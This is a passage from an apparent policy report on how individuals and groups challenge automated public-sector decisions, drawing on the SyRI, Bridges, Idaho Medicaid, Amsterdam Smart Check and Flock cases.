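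Freiesleben and colleagues then prove that the usual explanation methods establish something much weaker than either kind of error. Suppose the council tells Ruth that the system would have left her alone if her rent had been £5 lower. She may reasonably reply that two claims this similar should be treated the same. If she is right, the system is wrong about one of them, but that may be the hypothetical claim rather than hers. She would have shown only that the system makes an error on some case close to her own, and most models make some errors.

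### The evidence that can reverse a decision

Three kinds of evidence make a stronger challenge, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. The most straightforward is evidence that a fact was wrong and that correcting it would have changed the result, as in Ruth's case. Another is relevant information that the model never used. If software flags a student's work for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a teacher who saw them would drop the accusation whatever the software had calculated.

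The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person. Suppose the council trains 100 such models and 70 of them flag Ruth. Either those 70 are wrong about her or the other 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, assuming her data is correct. This is a good reason for an officer to look at the file before anyone stops a payment. It is a weaker reason for reversing the decision automatically, since the council can fairly point out that most of the models flagged her.

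Evidence also seems to matter in court. Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had finished. People who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and people who got none won one of 11. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence that access causes success, and Stewart does not claim that it does. Lawyers take strong cases and regulators publicise the ones they win, a selection problem Stewart acknowledges. A single researcher also did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, so well-argued cases were more likely to be counted as having access. Evidence is also not always enough. All six challenges to online platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability.

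### Letting people test altered inputs

Several proposals from 2026 would let people produce this evidence themselves. Huang and Grote suggest letting a person test a limited number of altered versions of her own case on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call a similar idea "what-if" access. Stewart would make such access a legal right that people could use before going to court, without the company having to reveal how its model works. Ruth might ask for five tests, the first with the double-counted £600 removed. If the flag disappeared, she would know that she needed to prove the £600 had been counted twice.

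One job applicant challenged a decision without having a formal right to contest it. After the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her, she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. A benefit claimant could hardly use the same method, because making a second claim with a false date of birth would be fraud.

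Fraudsters could use the tests to find out how much they can hide. Limiting the number of tests reduces this risk, and so does having an officer run them with the claimant and report only whether the flag would remain. In high-risk areas, Stewart would also allow access only through licensed representatives. This is probably necessary for a fraud score, but claimants would again have to find a representative, which the right was partly meant to avoid.

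A harder problem is that the tests show how the model scores people but not whether those scores are right. If the model gives single parents higher risk scores, Ruth can discover that she would not have been flagged if she were married, which is evidence of discrimination. But if it gives too much weight to an innocent pattern of bank deposits, she will learn only that changing the deposits changes her score. To show that the pattern is innocent, she would need results for thousands of other people, which only the council and its supplier have.

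### Review and remedy

Reviewers need the power to change the result, and enough time and information to use it. An officer who sees only the same score and incorrect income figure will usually reach the same answer. It helps if the reviewer did not make the first decision, looks at the original documents and has to give written reasons. The council should also publish what counts as a successful challenge, so that Ruth knows whether a letter from her lodger is enough or whether she needs his bank statements.

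Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation and design to consider a French welfare-fraud score from the points of view of a flagged claimant and the agency. The experts distinguished courts from other channels, and individual action from group action. They also warned that neither explanation nor contestation works if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values those safeguards are meant to serve. For example, an agency that uses the score mainly to cut spending can answer every appeal without changing the threshold for flagging claimants.

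People who appeal often want to argue about the policy behind a decision. In a large online experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave social media users different ways to appeal against a decision to remove content. None of the designs made users see the process as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. Many users objected to the goal of the moderation, or to a machine doing it, as well as to the decision about them. People can't raise those objections on an appeal form whose only question is "Which fact is wrong?"

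If Ruth wins, the remedy has to undo the consequences. The council should restart her payments, pay the ones she missed and cancel the £1,800. It should also correct the record that produced the score, or the system may flag her again next month, and tell any other agency that received the false figure. The GDPR generally requires organisations to pass on such corrections unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

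### How many mistakes appeals correct

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions in a year and 4 per cent of them, or 4,000, wrongly go against the person. If 10 per cent of those people appeal and 70 per cent of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 280, or 7 per cent, of the wrong decisions. The other 3,720 people are left with a wrong decision. The agency might still tell its council that it reversed only 280 decisions in 100,000, as though its error rate were 0.28 per cent.

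| Change to the system | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 3,720 |
| Every one of these appeals succeeds | 400 | 3,600 |
| Three times as many people appeal | 840 | 3,160 |
| The error rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent | 140 | 1,860 |

If reviewers made no mistakes, appeals would help only another 120 people. Getting more people to appeal does more good, and halving the error rate does far more than either.

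The closest official figures to this illustration come from American health insurance. Insurers there use algorithms for some decisions, but the data does not separate these out. KFF, a health research organisation, found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older and disabled people, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reviewed on appeal. In the market for individual insurance, people appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the refusals appealed.

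These appeal rates cover everyone who got a refusal, whereas the 10 per cent in the illustration covers only those who got a wrong one. People with a good case may appeal more often, so appeals could correct a larger share of errors than the official rates suggest. The only way to find out is to check refusals that nobody appealed against. Federal inspectors came close to this when they examined a random sample of 250 Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the requests had met Medicare's rules. Appeals alone would have suggested that about four refusals in five were wrong. The comparison is loose, because the years differ and doctors often send new documents with an appeal, but it shows that appeals are a poor guide to the error rate.

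A deployer should therefore draw a random sample of cases that nobody appealed and have an independent officer decide each one afresh, without seeing the score. In the illustration, about 3.6 per cent of those cases would be wrong, so a sample of 500 would turn up about 18 errors. That would put the true rate between 2 and 5 per cent, precise enough to show that 0.28 per cent is badly misleading. At an hour a file, the work would take one officer about a third of a working year. The deployer should add extra cases from groups that seldom appeal, such as people who don't speak the main language, and report them separately.

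The agency should also treat each reversal as a sign that the same error may have affected other people. If 70 of the 280 successful appeals involve a lodger's rent that the system counted twice, the fault has probably affected about 1,000 people, assuming that they appealed and won at the usual rate. The agency can search its records for claims with a lodger, recalculate them and refund people who never complained. If it waits for them to appeal, it will keep money that it knows it owes. Ruth has no reliable way to force that search through her own case, although people with a shared complaint can sometimes bring a class action, as disabled people in Idaho did in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

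## How a group can challenge a whole system

Ruth can prove that the council counted her lodger's rent twice, but she can't tell from one letter whether the score is harsher on single parents. A group could find out more. In the fraud-score city, single parents make up about a fifth of claimants but nearly half of those the score wrongly picks. If a tenants' association collected letters from 60 wrongly investigated claimants, about 28 would come from single parents, compared with 12 or 13 if the score treated everyone alike. This would be a good reason to demand the council's own figures, though it would not prove discrimination, because single parents might be keener than others to join.

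A group can also raise objections that an appeal form does not allow for. Pi and colleagues describe Dutch families who fought the design of a childcare-benefits algorithm, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Critics of an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy objected to its purpose because they thought it oversimplified a complex social problem. In Missouri, residents opposed a data centre partly because nobody had consulted them.

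### Five routes

A group usually has five ways to challenge a whole system, and often uses several at once. The costs and times below are rough estimates for Britain and the European Union.

| Route | Who can use it | Cost to the group | Usual time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator | People whose data the system uses, or a non-profit acting for them | Free | Months to years | A fine, or an order to change or stop the system |
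| Judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest, against a public body | Often tens of thousands of pounds, plus the other side's costs after a defeat | One to three years with an appeal | A ruling that the system or its rules are unlawful |
| Class or representative action | A few people, or an organisation, suing for everyone in the same position | High, so lawyers or investors often advance the money | Several years | Compensation, or a changed system for the whole group |
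| Independent audit | Researchers, journalists or public auditors who can get data or documents | From a few letters to a year's salaries | Months | Evidence for the other routes |
| Press and campaign | Anyone | Mostly people's time | Days to years | Withdrawal of the system, or a promise that nobody can enforce |

A regulator can demand documents that a claimant would never see, but it decides how thoroughly to investigate, and a foreign company may ignore it. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search tool from photographs on the internet. Several European regulators fined it, and Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no office or customers in the EU. The British regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, and in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing in the Court of Appeal over whether the law applied to the company (Crane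 (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR*).

In a judicial review, judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. A claimant in England must start the claim promptly, and normally within three months of the decision. This deadline is a serious obstacle when a public body has bought software without announcing it.

Class actions are well established in the United States but less settled in Europe. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of some four million iPhone users, because each of them would have had to prove damage. In the Netherlands, a foundation sued Amazon on behalf of millions of account holders. Houthoff's *Recent developments in data protection August 2025* (2025) explains that the Rotterdam court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Dutch law may require such a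 foundation to show that it is representative and has a track record, and whether the foundation needs a mandate from every person it claims to act for. Requiring individual mandates would end most such cases, because a foundation cannot collect a million signatures before it finds out what the company did.

An audit cannot force anyone to act, but it can provide evidence, and the other routes are weak without it. Outsiders can rarely test the model, so they usually work from documents. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and its local partners sent freedom of information requests to 21 Dutch municipalities about their profiling of residents. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* quotes a data protection officer who had warned colleagues about checks in poor districts: "We will find fraud here because we have looked". A council that searches only one neighbourhood will find all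 its fraud there, and a model trained on those results will rate the neighbourhood as risky.

A campaign can be the quickest way to challenge a system. When the government cancelled school exams in England in 2020, an algorithm helped set A-level grades, which determine university places. Students protested, and ministers withdrew the grades within days. They could do so quickly because teachers had already submitted their own grades.

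### What happened in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues wanted to know why some challenges succeed and others stall. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results. They added cases from news reports and from two academic collections of 40 and 48 cases. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept only disputes with a concrete demand, and stopped at 43, when they were learning nothing new from further cases.

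Pi and colleagues found four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually act after a loss, by complaining or suing. Public-interest groups support them, or act for people whose harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue alone. Unions, professional bodies and employees often object before any harm occurs, as Google's staff did over a contract with the Israeli government. The fourth kind is regulators. Including them is odd in a study of challenges "from below", but the Clearview fines show why a regulator can be the weaker party.

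The organisations under challenge responded in six ways, often combining them.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that employers made the hiring decisions |
| Denying harm or playing it down | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of home care, when nearly half had lost a substantial number |
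| Restricting who can bring a challenge, or where | Clearview argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a company based in New York |
| Defending the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed a false accusation on "poor investigative work" instead of the face-matching software |
| Keeping information secret | A developer's non-disclosure agreements stopped elected representatives from telling residents about a planned data centre |
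| Conceding a little, or slowly | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants while resisting an audit of the algorithm |

Courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's arguments, but only after the challengers had spent time and money answering them. Some of these responses may also be true. Pi and colleagues, for example, accept that the human operator is sometimes at fault.

Five factors shaped the outcomes. Challengers did better when they could trace a concrete harm to somebody's decision and when they formed a visible coalition. It also helped if the institution had a cheap alternative, if an authority could enforce the result, and if the challengers framed the dispute well, for example by connecting individual cases to a wider pattern. The A-level students had most of these advantages. Opponents of facial recognition in São Paulo's metro had a coalition and publicity, but the harm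 they feared was mostly in the future and the authorities had already paid for the system. The importance of each factor changed over time. Tracing the harm mattered most at the start, and enforcement mattered most once the challengers had won.

Pi and colleagues warn that they could study only disputes that reached the press, a court or a regulator. A claimants' group whose letter to its council went unanswered would not be among the 43. One of the two academic collections also consisted of systems that institutions had decided to discontinue, which probably raises the number of successes. The study therefore cannot show how often challenges work. Pi and colleagues drew the five factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain, so nobody knows yet how well the factors would predict the outcome of a new dispute. Their claim that a strong coalition cannot make up for a lack of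 legal enforcement seems overstated, since the A-level students won without a court order.

### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities and national agencies asked the social affairs minister to run it, usually on one neighbourhood. A separate agency linked their files and replaced names with codes. A risk model gave points for suspicious facts, and analysts examined the cases that scored above a cut-off. If a case still looked suspicious, the minister sent the agencies a "risk report", which they could use for up to two years. Nobody told the person concerned, though she could ask whether she was on the register.

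In March 2018 a coalition sued the Dutch state over SyRI. It included three civil rights groups, a body representing psychotherapists, the national council of benefit clients and two well-known writers. A trade union confederation joined later. The judges rejected the writers' claims because neither could show that SyRI had processed data about them, which hardly anyone could have shown given the secrecy. They also rejected the clients' council's claim because it had no legal personality. Four organisations could continue because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest. Without that rule, the state's secrecy might have protected SyRI from any challenge.

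The Hague District Court accepted much of the state's argument. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), it agreed that welfare fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. The last point helped the state considerably. DutchNews.nl reported in *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019) that officials had abandoned a trial in Rotterdam the previous summer, and that it was unclear whether SyRI had caught anyone in the four other areas where they had used it.

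The state lost because nobody outside it could check the system. The law did not disclose the risk indicators, how the model worked or how officials had validated it, and the judges could not find out either. They therefore could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. This risk mattered all the more because officials had run SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges held that the law lacked safeguards against discrimination, though they did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The law also allowed the use of almost every type of personal data, and no independent body reviewed projects in advance. On 5 February 2020 the judges declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect because they breached the right to private life.

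The coalition got only part of what it had asked for. The judges refused to order the state to publish the risk models or delete the data, and they left in force the section of the law that let agencies share data with one another. The state had to pay €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers, set by a fixed scale. That must have been a small fraction of what the nearly two-year case cost.

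Similar profiling continued after the SyRI judgment. Lighthouse Reports and its partner Argos obtained documents from Utrecht showing that city and national agencies were combining data to look for welfare fraud in Overvecht, a low-income district. They then found dozens of other neighbourhoods with the same kind of project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes risk indicators such as being a single mother who has a baby while on welfare. Members of the original coalition concluded that the government had kept using a slightly altered SyRI. The minister ordered an external review, but the government said it would halt all neighbourhood-based projects against benefits fraud only after further local reporting.

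Parliament was meanwhile considering a broader data-sharing law that opponents called "Super-SyRI". OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* cited the bill as evidence that the government was repeating the same approach. The law took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It covers named partnerships, including ones against organised crime and hidden assets. Because of this limit and the safeguards set out in a separate decree, it isn't simply SyRI under a new name. The 2020 ruling is still useful to challengers. Privacy First (2026), one of the winning groups, relied on it in July in an appeal against the Dutch law on number-plate cameras, arguing that judges should review such a law fully and not just for obvious errors.

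### Facial recognition in Wales and London

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was not on any police watchlist. In December 2017 he was near a South Wales Police facial recognition camera on a shopping street, and in March 2018 near another outside a defence exhibition. The cameras compared each passing face with a list of 400 to 800 people and deleted the scan if there was no match. Over about 50 such operations, the force may have scanned 500,000 faces. With the support of Liberty, a campaign group, Bridges sought judicial review. He lost in 2019 and appealed.

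Edward Bridges won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Police officers had too much discretion because no clear rule governed where they could use facial recognition cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because the force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required, though the judges said there was no clear evidence that it was biased.

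Bridges lost his argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. That fairly described his two encounters with the cameras but left out the other half a million scans. The judgment therefore set out the paperwork police forces needed but did not require them to stop using the cameras.

In September 2024, London's Metropolitan Police adopted a policy that allows live facial recognition only in crime hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets rules for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment for each use. Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that it still left officers too much discretion. Seven months before the policy,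 officers near London Bridge had stopped Thompson because the system matched him to a picture of his brother, and had threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

In April 2026 two judges in the High Court of Justice dismissed the claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). They held that the new policy did not have the faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. They refused to admit an expert's reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked, because neither question was relevant to whether the policy was clear enough to be law. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was expected.

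British police now use facial recognition far more than they did when Bridges won. More than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, nearly as many as South Wales Police scanned in all the operations Bridges complained about. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the Metropolitan Police planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The government has also paid to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales.

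Ministers promised a specific law, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November. These plans, which may lead to better rules, address some of Bridges's complaints, but they came six years after he won his case, when many more cameras were in use.

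### Idaho's secret formula

In Idaho, the public insurance programme Medicaid pays for care that helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home. The state used a formula to set each person's yearly budget. After the state cut many of the budgets, recipients and their families asked how it had calculated the amounts, and it replied that the formula was a trade secret. In 2012 some of them sued, and their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people.

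The claimants could not challenge a formula they had not seen, so they argued that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. A person who does not know why her budget fell cannot meaningfully contest the cut. The judge barred the state from cutting budgets until it gave people proper notice, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2015.

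The lawsuit also forced the state to hand over the formula, which turned out to be poor. According to Richard Eppink, the claimants' lawyer from the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, the state had discarded two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge held that the tool set budgets arbitrarily and so violated due process. The claimants had used a procedural argument to obtain the technical evidence that helped them win.

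The next year, Idaho agreed in a settlement to replace the tool. Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not fully replaced it in 2026, fourteen years after the case began. They class the result as minimal or unresolved, which is a little harsh, since the claimants had won protection from unexplained cuts. To avoid a similar delay, an agreement to replace a system should set a deadline, name someone outside the agency to report on progress, and say which rules apply to people's benefits if the agency misses the deadline.

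### Why arguments about procedure do better

In all three cases the claimants did best when they argued that the deployer had failed to publish its criteria, check for bias, or give reasons. A group can often prove such a failure from the deployer's documents, or from their absence, whereas proving that a model is inaccurate or biased requires data that the deployer holds. Secrecy can even help a procedural claim. The Dutch state could not show that SyRI had adequate safeguards because it refused to explain how the system worked.

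Judges are also more comfortable with questions about notices, reasons and powers, which they rule on every week. They are reluctant to decide whether a camera catches enough criminals to justify its use, and usually leave that to the government. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to argue about due process because the institution starts a technical debate with all the information. Teachers in Houston, Texas, used this approach against a secret formula that rated their performance, and won a favourable settlement.

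The evidence comes from a few well-known cases. In London, Thompson and Carlo's procedural claim failed because the police had by then written the missing rules. Even a deployer that loses on procedure can usually fix the procedure and carry on. It may still collect the same data, use it for the same purpose and focus mostly on the same neighbourhoods.

A group that wants a system gone should use a procedural win to gain time and documents. If the city had to suspend its fraud score until it published error rates, the tenants' association would have a few months to show councillors that single parents were over three times as likely as other claimants to face a wrongful investigation. Councillors would then have to decide whether that is acceptable, even if judges never ruled on it.

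### When the deployer is right

Some challenges fail because the deployer has the better case. The judges who heard Thompson's claim did not doubt that officers had stopped the wrong man, but they found that the policy limited officers' discretion well enough, and that a mistake under a set of rules does not make the rules unlawful. They also criticised Carlo for giving evidence as an advocate, and warned that irrelevant material wastes the court's time and the other side's money, which comes from taxpayers when the defendant is a police force.

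Deployers also complain that a lawsuit can keep a useful system from the people it would help. The Croydon trial led to 173 arrests, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and the Home Office reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. That comparison cannot show that the cameras caused the fall, since crime may have dropped in similar districts without them. But a court order against the cameras might have left some of the arrested suspects free. The harm was more obvious in Kenya, where people could not get identity cards while judges paused the Maisha Namba scheme.

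A legal claim does not normally stop a system by itself, so litigation causes delay less often than this suggests. The SyRI rules stayed in force for the nearly two years the case lasted. Delay starts when a judge grants a temporary order, and judges are supposed to weigh the harm of waiting first. A group has a stronger case for such an order if it asks for no more than it needs. In the fraud-score city, it could seek an order requiring the council to keep paying claimants during an investigation, while leaving investigators free to use the score.

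Another complaint is that campaigners claim to speak for people who disagree with them. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government says it considered a survey of 3,920 adults and talks with under-represented groups. The Home Office announcement of the same day reports strong support for police use of the technology and a need for stronger safeguards. Big Brother Watch has no mandate from the people of Croydon, so councillors have good reason to consult more widely before they act on a campaign's demands. But the lack of a mandate is a poor reason to stop the group from suing, because a popular system can still be unlawful and the people it harms may be a small minority.

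A deployer that wins also gains a judgment it can cite, but only on the questions the claimants raised. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the Met's policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The Met can cite the High Court's finding that its rules were clear enough, but it cannot claim that the court approved of scanning 470,000 people to make 173 arrests.

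## Stopping a system and keeping it stopped

On 6 August 2026 the city council of Binghamton, New York, passed a resolution urging the mayor, Jared Kraham, to end the contracts for the city's licence-plate cameras. The council had held a public session the month before with the police, a policing researcher and the supplier, Flock Safety. Pipe Dream (2026), Binghamton University's student newspaper, quotes the resolution as stating that the authority to terminate the contracts "rests with the Mayor". Kraham defended the cameras, so residents who had persuaded the council still had to persuade him.

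### Who can stop a system

A court can strike down the rules behind a system, as the judges in The Hague did with SyRI, but this usually takes years. A regulator can act without waiting for anyone to sue. In November 2024, journalists exposed a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to pick out people for benefit-fraud checks. The data protection authority got involved in June 2025, and the agency then dropped the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

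A legislature can ban a technology outright, and whoever controls the budget can cut off its funding. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, describes two partial halts from August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott stopped Texas state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, but cities could still pay for their own. Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways, but not from city streets.

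Suppliers can also withdraw. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that Clearview AI told the Canadian privacy commissioners investigating it that it would stop offering face recognition in Canada. Before starting a campaign, a group should find out who signed the contract, who pays for it and who decides on renewal, because these may be three different people.

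### Why systems end

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab spent much of 2020 looking for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in several countries, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Governments had put 31 of these systems into use before stopping them. They dropped nine after a pilot and three during development, and the other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that seem to have come before any use. The researchers then recorded every factor that contributed to each decision.

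| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated or criticised it | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review was critical | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
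| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so they cannot show which factor was decisive. Poor performance is the most common factor, but an agency under public pressure may find it easier to admit that a system did not work than that the protesters had a point. Cost has no row, so an agency that thought a system too expensive for what it achieved probably appears in the first row. The row for legal action can also mislead, because nine of its 19 cases were council bans, which followed years of campaigning.

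In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied public opposition more directly by building timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. They found the campaigns through incident databases, web searches and conversations with experts. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems in at least one place. The researchers chose cases partly for variety and available documentation, so this figure is not a success rate. They also left out systems that owners quietly dropped because of cost.

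In most of the 24 cases the owner chose to stop, though few owners explained why. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child-welfare tool two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. Cases that went through courts or regulators took far longer. The lawyers for Idaho's Medicaid recipients worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than systems built into an agency's daily work. When courts ruled against formulas for allocating care, officials had to set up another process quickly, for instance by training human assessors.

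The reason for halting a system affects how long the halt lasts. A supplier can return with better cameras if a council dropped the old ones for misreading plates, or with a discount if it dropped them because of the price. Neither would address the objection of residents who do not want the city to record their journeys at all.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ended its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, mainly because it failed the city's own tests, although the people it would have scored had told the city to stop 20 months earlier. Before the model, caseworkers decided which welfare applications looked suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first check. Officials hoped it would flag fewer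 people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by *MIT Technology Review* and two partners.

The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that "everyone was against it".

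In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It argued that using year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that residents had no democratic control over such algorithms, and that the city would be processing a lot of personal data to find very few irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. The city's account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, confirms that the developers responded by removing variables that might discriminate. They kept the model, which the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved.

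The city then ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had staff check the ones it flagged. It measured bias by this figure for each group:

- people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group who applied

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of those with it. Foreigners were therefore about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. The disparity reverses when wrongful flags are counted as a share of the people flagged. Of the foreigners the model flagged, 33.3 per cent had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 39.6 per cent of the Dutch. The city preferred the first measure because it shows how much each group bears the burden of needless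 investigations.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March of that year.

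| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14 per cent), foreigners (30 per cent) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost double) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Live pilot | Women (22 per cent) and Dutch nationals |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. A low cut-off was probably part of the cause. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but had no equally simple remedy for the new bias.

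The city describes the model more favourably, reporting fewer false alarms and better performance than the old method and calling the bias test inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case because it published the underlying figures, which the city had calculated.

The project manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000. The requirement to prevent discrimination acted much like a stop rule, and it was effective partly because caseworkers could still do the job without the model.

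The decision left two problems. Applicants went back to caseworkers, whose choices the city had also found to be biased, and by June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The second problem is that the city stopped because of bias, while the Participation Council had stressed that the system processed thousands of people's data to find a few irregularities. A model that passed the bias test would remove the alderman's objection but not the Participation Council's. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that Amsterdam would not use AI on welfare applicants again, but his statement does not bind the next alderman.

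The Participation Council will not be able to object, because the city council abolished it in January 2024. The city's executive had proposed this about two weeks after the pilot ended. In its official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and that it would consult organisations representing recipients while it prepared a new one. Nothing in the notice connects the abolition with Smart Check. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city marks the model as out of use but still lists the benefits it expected before the pilot, including better judgement than its staff. An official elsewhere who found the entry could easily conclude that Smart Check had succeeded.

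### The Flock cancellations

Flock's American customers began leaving in large numbers in 2025 and 2026. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) puts the number at 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. The figures come from Secure Justice, the group that is suing Oakland over its plate readers. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew, and its dates usually refer to a vote or an announcement rather than the day the cameras were switched off. The total is therefore a better measure of decisions against Flock than of cameras removed. King's *Institute for Justice Unveils New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader* (2026) announced a second list in August, from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that also opposes warrantless use of the cameras.

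Several scandals coincided that summer. Opponents were already angry that federal immigration agencies had reportedly searched Flock's data. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock information. The *Texas Tribune* revealed that a state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for cameras. The Los Angeles inspector general found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

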